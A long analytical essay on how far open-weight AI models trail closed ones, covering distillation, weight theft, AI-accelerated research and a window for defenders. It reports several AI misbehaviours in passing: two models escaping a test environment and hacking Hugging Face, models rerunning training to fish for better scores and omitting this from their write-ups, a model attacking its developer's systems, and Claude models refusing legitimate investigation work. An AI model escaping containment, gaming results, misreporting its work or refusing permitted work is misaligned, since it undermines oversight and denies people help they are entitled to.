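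This shortage delays open-weight developers but doesn't stop them, because any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year. A rough calculation shows how long the delay should be. Suppose every developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI find that additions of new capacity are growing worldwide. Suppose also that better methods triple what each chip achieves, as the RAND study on algorithmic secrets found for 2012 to 2023. Effective computing power, which counts both, then grows 7.5-fold a year. A developer with 1/R of the leader's effective computing power reaches the leader's current level after:

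lag in years = log R / log 7.5

A tenfold shortage of computing power implies a lag of about 14 months. The measured lag is only four to eight months, so something else must be closing part of the gap. The estimate is rough, because the growth figure covers all AI chips and the shortage may be smaller in training runs than in total budgets. But for a tenfold shortage to produce a lag of only eight months, effective computing power would have to grow about 30-fold a year.

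By the same formula, each doubling of the shortage adds about four months to the lag. Epoch AI guesses that the shortage has stayed roughly constant so far, which would explain why the lag has too. It doubts that the gap between American and Chinese developers will narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic production hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, has said that the gap may be widening. Chinese developers could still get more computing power by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and in the longer run China may make enough of its own.

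### Learning from the leaders

A developer that is behind can skip many experiments if it knows what worked for the leader. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Developers in such cases benefit partly from just knowing that the thing can be done, which no lab can hide while selling a product that does it.

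Researchers also carry methods from job to job. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes this as a frequent way for algorithmic secrets to move between companies and countries. But people and ideas move toward the leaders too. Closed labs read the open developers' papers, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Copying also takes time, since a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it.

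Because of this copying, the gap widens and narrows in cycles, as Cloutier and colleagues describe. One lab makes an advance, and then the others work out what it did and catch up. An estimate made just after an advance will show a larger gap than one made just before the next.

Catching up is faster when a developer can reuse an old model. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer refines the base model with good worked solutions and practice on problems that a computer can check. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier. In tests by Japan's AI safety institute, the newer model was more than twice as good at developing exploits. So a dangerous skill can improve a great deal without new pre-training.

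Closed developers also shorten the lag when they hold finished models back for testing. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that this doesn't explain the fast catch-up of 2026, because the practice is old. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days after it finished training. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic finished Mythos at most 114 days before it released Claude Fable.

### Distillation: what labs allege and what experiments show

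Distillation can help at several points in training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a developer can ask a stronger model to write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the answers of a model in training. Grading matters for long tasks because their results can be hard to check. While checking a sum is easy, it takes a good model to judge whether a program still works after being rewritten in another language.

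Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but didn't say who was behind it. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable and of using advanced, export-controlled Nvidia chips. China's embassy in Washington objected in April to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S.", as quoted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

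The accusers are competitors and a rival government. Still, the companies can see the traffic on their own servers, so there is good reason to believe that someone harvested their models' answers on a large scale. The public evidence is weaker on which models were trained on those answers and how much the training helped.

The quantities would certainly be large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked solutions to train R1. If the three companies split the exchanges equally, each would have about eight to 21 times as many tokens as that, which is less than the orders-of-magnitude difference CNAS describes.

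Experiments with open models show that distillation works, within limits. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, a version with 32 billion weights scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 84% and 34%. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which also used distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, although other improvements also contributed.

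From evidence like this, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If "several" means between three and five, the formula gives these lags for a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power:

| Savings from distillation | Remaining shortage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | about 14 months |
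| 3-fold | 3.3-fold | about 7 months |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | about 4 months |

The last two rows span most of the measured range. That doesn't prove distillation closed the gap, because clever engineering and copied ideas could also have closed it.

Opinions differ widely on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Mahmood, a witness before the China committee in April, described Chinese successes as part of a state-backed campaign of extraction and theft. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators the same month that distillation was unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also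 argues that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese labs have built such good models.

Nobody outside the Chinese labs can currently determine how much the harvested answers help. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without those answers, and CNAS puts the cost of such runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark patterns are weak evidence. Chinese models do best on mathematics, science and programming, where good answers are easy to harvest, but a company short of chips would also choose to work on those skills. CNAS argues more persuasively that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to keep up these campaigns if they gained nothing. This suggests a real benefit but gives little indication of its size. Toner's position fits the public evidence better than the committee's, although the committee also had classified briefings.

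### Did closed models keep their hacking skills from Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on general benchmarks but could not complete a single exploit in the government tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain the difference. They block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of exploits. The government testers had switched such filters off, so they measured a skill that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service. If this is right, a lab can keep a dangerous skill out of open-weight models by preventing its public models from demonstrating it.

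Later models make this doubtful as a general rule. American security agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too, yet within a month of the Kimi K3 tests it launched GLM-5.3, which can build working exploits. Z.AI may have got around the filters or trained the skill directly. A model can learn from its own attempts because it is immediately clear whether an exploit has crashed a program or taken control of it. Epoch AI argues more broadly that distillation can't fully explain reasoning skills, which usually need large-scale practice of this kind. The hypothesis also implies a longer lag for hacking than for other skills, but CAISI measured a shorter one for GLM-5.2. Withheld answers may still explain the Kimi K3 results.

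### How much security changes the lag

If distillation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of three to five, stopping it completely would lengthen the lag to about 14 months, from the current four to seven. The premise that security doesn't affect the lag would then be false if security is defined broadly to include checking who opens accounts, hiding the model's reasoning and watching for mass harvesting of its outputs.

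Labs could block only part of this distillation. Someone harvesting answers can spread requests across the developer's own service, several cloud companies and resellers, so that each sees only a fragment. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models. Stricter checks would also stop legitimate customers, as Toner warns. And once one Chinese developer's model has learned a skill, the other Chinese developers can train on that model's answers without contacting an American company. Still, under the formula, halving the savings from distillation would add about four months to the lag, the same as doubling the shortage of chips.

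Labs could also stop people from harvesting their strongest models' answers by keeping those models from the public, which has been partly tried once. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected users. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench about four months later, no longer than the usual lag. This wasn't a clean test, because GPT-5.5 was publicly available in the meantime, but there is no sign from it that restricting one model holds the others back.

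Weight security on its own does much less to lengthen the lag. A lab could make its weights impossible to steal and still lose its models' answers through the API and its methods through departing staff. None of the thieves in the cases Toner lists is known to have taken a frontier model's weights. A hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 took information about its methods, a Google employee convicted in January 2026 took chip designs among other documents, and the hackers who broke into the data supplier Mercor in April took four terabytes of data. As long as open-weight developers are catching up without stolen weights, protecting weights better can't slow them down.

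Weak security around closed models' weights could speed up open-weight developers, however. A developer that stole a closed model could query it without limit on its own machines. No one would close its accounts or hide the model's reasoning. It could also remove the model's refusals with further training, which would give it the hacking examples that The Decoder thinks Moonshot lacked. It could then train its own model on the answers and publish that model instead of the stolen one. Judging by GLM-5.3, a developer with a good base model could do this in about two months. Weight security therefore helps keep the lag from shrinking, even if improving it wouldn't make the lag grow.

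Stopping distillation would also give labs a reason to spend more on protecting weights. If it lengthened the lag from seven months to 14, stolen weights would be worth four times as much under the earlier model of a single theft.

### Why companies publish, and why they stop

The lag also depends on open-weight developers continuing to release the weights of their best models, and companies often change their minds about doing so. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open AI was the way forward. By April 2026, Epoch AI had described reports that Meta would keep its next model closed, and then a plan to offer open versions "eventually". Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1, while Alibaba has been leaning toward closed releases. Mozilla notes that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

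Giving models away attracts users but doesn't fund the next training run. The House committee reports that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses, supported by state investment funds and subsidized computing power. Some of their new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first list-price increase for an open model.

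A company that wants both income and goodwill can sell access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights on November 4. Mozilla's September chart of the ten best models has a separate category for weights that a developer has promised but not delivered. These waits have been short, but they add directly to the lag.

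### The dispute in Washington

American critics of Chinese open-weight models mostly want to replace them. The House committee's report makes twelve recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A bill described in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) would also promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

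The committee argues that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Its example is GLM-5.3, which it says matched a five-month-old American model at building exploits. That lag is only slightly shorter than six months and falls within the range evaluators had already measured. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with Kimi K3, which was released ten weeks later and rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks. But Kimi K3 was still three to six months behind at hacking, around the bottom of Amodei's range.

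Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposes a ban on Chinese models, arguing that it would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It also gives an example of open weights helping defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Claude models refused much of the investigation work because it resembled hacking, so Hugging Face finished it with a version of GLM-5.2.

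The outcome of this dispute has little effect on the value of stolen weights. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using Chinese models, but the files would stay on the internet, and a criminal deciding whether to steal a closed model could still download them. An American open-weight program would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing. By Raschka's measure, the best free alternative in early December would have been almost twice as old without the Chinese models.

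### China's limits so far

The decisions that matter most are therefore China's, and its government has sent mixed signals. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met leading companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Later that month, Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against giving that statement too much weight, because Xi then said that AI must remain secure and controllable. Webster thought China had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

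The government's next move favored publication. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list and required companies to register exports of them in the meantime, according to *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The notice exempted technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that companies wanting to open-source AI technology would get automatic licenses, more or less on the day they applied. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open releases and overseas licensing.

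Hacking could be an exception. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. GLM-5.3 can already help find flaws and do some of the malicious-code work. If officials apply the rules to general-purpose models with these skills, the open-weight lag could grow for hacking while staying the same for everything else.

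Companies have begun to make a similar distinction themselves. DeepSeek published a policy on December 3 that requires separate approval to release the weights of a model cleared for its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns by comparing a model with competing models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

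| Tier | Strength in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model but below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis and mitigation, tests without outside safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Analysis showing a safety margin below critical thresholds, and the committee's approval |

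Any model that would shorten the lag in one of these areas has to beat the best existing open-weight model, which puts it in L2 or L3. The policy therefore slows those releases and leaves others alone. But the levels are relative to the best open-weight model available, so if Moonshot publishes a stronger one, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without changing. This means a single less cautious developer could loosen the rules for DeepSeek too. The policy also relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits, so it is hard to predict how many models it will hold back.

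MiniMax has gone further with its new model, M4. It restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. MiniMax says M4 broke published encryption schemes with no known weaknesses and attacked the company's own systems during testing. The company therefore has a more dangerous model than the one it gives away, as does Moonshot, which weakened exploit writing in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

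As of early December 2026, a general end to Chinese open-weight releases looks unlikely. Longer waits before release and weakened hacking skills in the released models look likely, because several companies have already chosen them.

### If publication stops

Suppose the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their models but kept improving them in private. The argument for a limit of a few months would then lead to different conclusions for different thieves. In the earlier model, a thief's edge on the day of the theft is the frontier's monthly progress times the lag of the thief's own models or of the free ones, whichever is smaller. The table assumes that the frontier gains two points a month and that both lags are four months when publication stops.

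| Months since the last open release | Edge for a criminal group with no models of its own | Edge for a rival developer that stays four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points | 8 points |
| 6 | 20 points | 8 points |
| 12 | 32 points | 8 points |

The criminal group's edge also stops shrinking after the theft, because no better free model arrives. Without that limit, good weight security could protect years of advantage against such a thief. Nothing changes for the rival developer, whose own models still catch up with the stolen one in four months. A government that can use its country's best private models is in the same position.

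But if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI kept their best weights private, criminals could steal from one that was easier to break into than the leading American labs, and get a model only a few months behind Anthropic's or OpenAI's. American labs could then keep criminals more than a few months behind only if their closest competitors guarded their own weights equally well.

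## Can a thief gain more than the lag suggests?

Published lags start on the day customers can use a closed model. The weights exist before then, so someone who breaks into the lab early enough can take a model that nobody outside has. If that model is m months ahead of the best public one, and open-weight developers stay their usual L months behind the public frontier, they need L + m months to match the stolen model instead of L.

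### How far ahead are unreleased models?

Labs rarely reveal when they finish a model, but they have described some models, or given them to a few users, well before everyone could use them.

| Model | What happened earlier | Days before public release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI finished training it | 218 |
| o3 (2025) | OpenAI announced it | 117 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a related model, to selected users | 63 |
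| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | OpenAI gave it to trusted partners | about 13 |

The third case is the best documented. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes Claude Fable 5 as a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with additional guardrails, and Raschka's figures date Fable 5's release to June 9. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and, according to the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had probably been using it internally for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues put the whole wait at 114 days at most, so Anthropic had the weights for two to four months before the public got Fable 5.

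The wait for GPT-5.6 Sol looks much shorter. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported the preview for partners on June 26, and 13 days later, on July 9, *GPT-5.6* (Willison, 2026) described it as OpenAI's latest flagship. OpenAI must have had the weights before the preview, so the wait was at least 13 days.

A competitor can also end a lab's lead early by releasing an equally good model. If Anthropic finished Mythos at most 114 days before June 9, it finished in mid-February or later. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was close to Mythos Preview on most hacking tests. Mythos was therefore ahead of every public model on those tests for at most about ten weeks, although it stayed ahead for longer at writing exploits.

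Two to four months seems a fair range for m. Adding it to a lag of four to eight months gives a total of six to 12 months. Nathan Lambert estimates in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026) that open developers reproduce a capability six to 18 months after it first exists inside a closed lab, a range with the same lower end but a higher upper end.

In the earlier model of a single theft, the total advantage grows with the square of the time until free models catch up. It becomes g(L + m)²/2, again with the frontier gaining two points a month:

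| Unreleased lead (m) | Total advantage if L = 4 months | Total advantage if L = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 16 point-months | 49 point-months |
| 2 months | 36 point-months | 81 point-months |
| 3 months | 49 point-months | 100 point-months |
| 4 months | 64 point-months | 121 point-months |

When the lag is four months, stealing an unreleased model that is three months ahead of the public frontier is worth three times as much as stealing a released one. The unreleased lead matters even more to a rival developer whose own best models are only two months behind the public frontier. That rival would gain four point-months from stealing a released model and 25 from stealing the unreleased one.

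These totals assume the thief gets the finished model. Labs keep training a model for part of the time before its release, so weights copied at the start of the wait may be weaker than the released ones. The totals for the longest waits are therefore probably too high.

The unreleased lead could also grow. Buntz reported that a US export-control directive was keeping Fable 5 from the public when OpenAI gave Sol to its partners. When a lab withholds a dangerous model, by choice or on government orders, its computers contain something worth more to a thief than anything it sells.

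### Banerjee's reasons for stealing weights

Banerjee reviews the possible motives for theft in a short post that he calls hastily written, and finds several weak. He thinks selling access to a stolen model would be unprofitable unless the model was unreleased and unusually cheap for its ability. Even then, he expects the robbed company would release its best model and undercut the thief.

He also doesn't expect thieves to learn much about how the lab trains its models, since weights reveal little beyond the architecture. But if the lab had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief could extract the secrets by asking the model about them. Banerjee adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already.

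A thief might publish the weights on principle. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to, because it would damage its diplomatic relations once the theft became known. The developer could prove the theft if it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. He also lists thieves who want to remove a model's safeguards and misuse it, and a model that copies itself to escape its developer's control. A short lag doesn't make an escaped model less dangerous.

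The motive Banerjee takes most seriously is faster AI research. In his example, OpenAI uses a future GPT-8 internally to do research five times as fast. A country that stole GPT-8 could speed up its own research in the same way and leapfrog the leaders much more easily. It could do this without showing the model to anyone outside, so the passphrase wouldn't help OpenAI. If the model doesn't speed up research, Banerjee thinks it may not be worth stealing, especially since the lab would tighten its security afterward and the thief might get only one chance.

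### How a few months could become a lasting lead

The argument for a limit of L months depends on the thief having no advantage left once free models catch up. That assumption fails if the theft speeds up the thief's research, because the thief keeps whatever it discovered in the meantime.

A small extension of the model shows how much this could matter. Let research without AI have a speed of 1. The stolen model raises the thief's speed to a, while the best free model on the day of the theft would have raised it to b. Suppose free models then improve steadily until they also give a speed of a, after L + m months. The extra research that the thief has done by then is:

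lasting gain = (a − b)(L + m)/2

The unit is a month of research at the speed of people working without AI. With L = 4 and m = 3, so seven months in all:

| Speed with the stolen model (a) | Speed with the best free model at first (b) | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.6 months |
| 5 | 1.7 | 11.6 months |

Competitors using the new free models would also work at the higher speed, so they would need less time to make the same progress (a little over two months in the last row). But the thief would be working at that speed too and would stay two months ahead unless the others copied its results. The table also leaves out feedback. If the thief's discoveries produced better models, which then sped up its research further, the lead would keep growing. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* refers to this possibility when it describes a decisive advantage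 for whichever company automates AI research first.

The lab that lost the model still has it, and probably has more chips than the thief. If both do research at the same speed, the thief stops falling further behind but doesn't overtake the lab. Banerjee's leapfrogging would also require the thief to use the model better than its developer does, or the developer to slow down. A stolen model gives a lagging country a better chance of overtaking other followers than of overtaking the leader.

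### Do today's models speed up AI research?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data on computing power, staffing and benchmark scores. They used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

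Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Also, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the result.

Unreleased models matter here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

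Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also derive this figure from METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In the group's most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They rely on METR's report more than on any other evidence, so their forecast shares its uncertainty.

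In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that the speed-up was only 1.2 times in May 2026. The best free models of November were roughly as good as closed models from the summer, so 1.2 is a plausible, perhaps low, guess for how much they could speed up a thief's research. The first row of the table above uses those two numbers. On this evidence, a thief who stole Anthropic's best model in November would have gained a lasting lead of less than two months, even with Anthropic's chips and staff.

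Banerjee's factor of five is a long way off, because researchers can become far more productive without progress speeding up nearly as much. In an informal poll in April, 130 of Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that Anthropic concluded overall progress was still less than twice as fast, because testing new ideas takes computing power. Anthropic thought doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one in the poll. But the researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would already make progress 1.75 times as fast.

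Both views fit a simple rule, in which the speed of progress is productivity raised to a power below one:

speed of progress = productivity^e

Greenblatt's numbers imply that e is about 0.4, and Anthropic's imply about 0.19. For progress to be five times as fast as normal, researchers would have to be more than 50 times as productive under the first value and over 5,000 times as productive under the second. METR's later estimate is closer to Greenblatt's view, but even on his numbers, helping individual researchers seems unlikely to speed up progress fivefold. That would probably take AI that can do most of the research itself.

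Models can't do that yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the last stage of training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

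Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from changes the rules didn't allow. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5 made no real progress. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

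Two newer models probably knew the paper from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the human method without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 couldn't match the original result even when given the full text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. This was a single task, though, and Owen and Bye stress how quickly scores have been rising.

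Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help but fell short on the research itself.

This is compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant can speed up a research team without being able to replace it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use Sol at every stage, from debugging training systems to running experiments. For now, a thief gets this benefit only if it already has good researchers, and someone has to check the model's results. That excludes criminals and most governments, but not a rival developer.

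The amount a thief could gain could change before a lab notices. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic can't safely wait for proof that a model is valuable to a thief before protecting it, since that proof may come months after the weights exist.

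A thief who wanted to build later models would also want Anthropic's methods. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an automated researcher, but are less sure it could steal the weights. Anthropic seems to consider such information valuable. It removed from its public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

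### Does capability arrive in jumps?

The simple model assumes steady progress, but a theft is worth more just after the frontier has jumped, as it had when GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Suppose the frontier jumps eight points and open-weight models do the same four months later. A thief who steals the new model immediately has an eight-point lead over open-weight models for all four months. That is 32 point-months, twice the total under steady progress. Stealing the same model the day before open-weight models catch up would gain almost nothing. If a thief has only one chance, as Banerjee suggests, the timing could matter more than the average lag.

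Mythos Preview looks like such a jump. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's chart shows a rise of about eight points in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken around six months. Anthropic credited the gain to human research and withheld the details. Nine days later it announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

The jump is less obvious on other scales. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates place Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but attributes it to reasoning models, which date from 2024. METR's data on internal models also look more like a steeper trend since October 2025 than a single jump. Mythos may have been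 a real advance that looks sudden partly because the public could see only a few of the steps before it.

If a thief needs a model for very long tasks, much of its value can come from the last few months of progress, even when progress is steady. At the fastest of METR's doubling times, 89 days, the frontier gained about 80% of its present task length in the last seven months.

Some abilities, like writing exploits, are useful only once they are complete. No open-weight model was known to be able to write exploits until GLM-5.3 appeared in August, so someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had this ability about four months before anyone else without access to a closed model. Fully automated AI research could be a much larger threshold of the same kind. If it made progress five times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 20 months of research at the normal pace.

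### What it takes to run a stolen model

In the Interconnects post, Lambert was answering people who feared an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. Like Brundage, he argued that weights alone don't give people a model's full capability, because they also need its tools, enough chips, and the software to run the model on those chips.

Lambert guesses that Mythos has around eight trillion weights, against about one trillion for the largest open models at the time. Running it would take on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and it might still be slow. He warns against relying on the exact figures, but his conclusion that far fewer people can run a model of that size than can download it doesn't depend on them.

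Some of these obstacles are worse for thieves. Developers and users of open-weight models share software for running them, while thieves would have to get an unfamiliar model working by themselves and in secret. But the tools they would lack are ordinary code, which takes up far less space than the weights, and someone already inside the lab's systems might be able to copy both.

The cost of the chips deters only small thieves. At Lambert's price, running one installation for seven months would cost about $2 million, which a government or a rich criminal group could easily pay. Speeding up a research program would cost much more, since labs run many copies of their models at once. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as ordinary customers do. A thousand of Lambert's installations would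 need 100,000 chips and cost $10 million a day, and experiments would need more chips.

A Chinese developer with a tenth of a leading lab's computing power would have to divide that power between running the stolen model and testing the model's ideas, so it would probably gain less than the 1.7-fold speed-up estimated for Anthropic. A criminal group could afford one installation of the model and use it for hacking, but it has no research program to speed up.

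## What does a delay of months do against misuse?

A criminal group that only needs a model good enough to break into its targets can download one as soon as open-weight models reach that level. Weight security delays this kind of misuse. How much the delay helps depends on how the likely victims use it, and the hacking models of 2026 are the first chance to check this.

### The preparation window

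Defenders can use the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones to prepare, because they can already see what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She says developers could lengthen it by keeping new models private for longer, and better testing and forecasting could help defenders learn earlier what is coming. To prepare for hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI into common security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

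Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out a more general version that divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and wider damage follows from that. Restricting a model acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three by discouraging misuse, making attacks fail, and limiting the damage when they succeed. For an attack on a power grid, adaptation could mean better detection of intruders, AI-assisted defense, and spare equipment with a plan for quick repairs. One of their reasons for not relying on restrictions is that models leak, as Meta's Llama did online a week after researchers first got access to it.

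AISI also describes open-weight models' lag in hacking as time to prepare, specifically for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Most organizations don't have that access at the start of this period, so they depend on the few that do.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. It gave the model to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier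 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its figures for May 22 show how little of that work had turned into fixes:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers (some unchecked) | 530 |
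| Patched | 75 |

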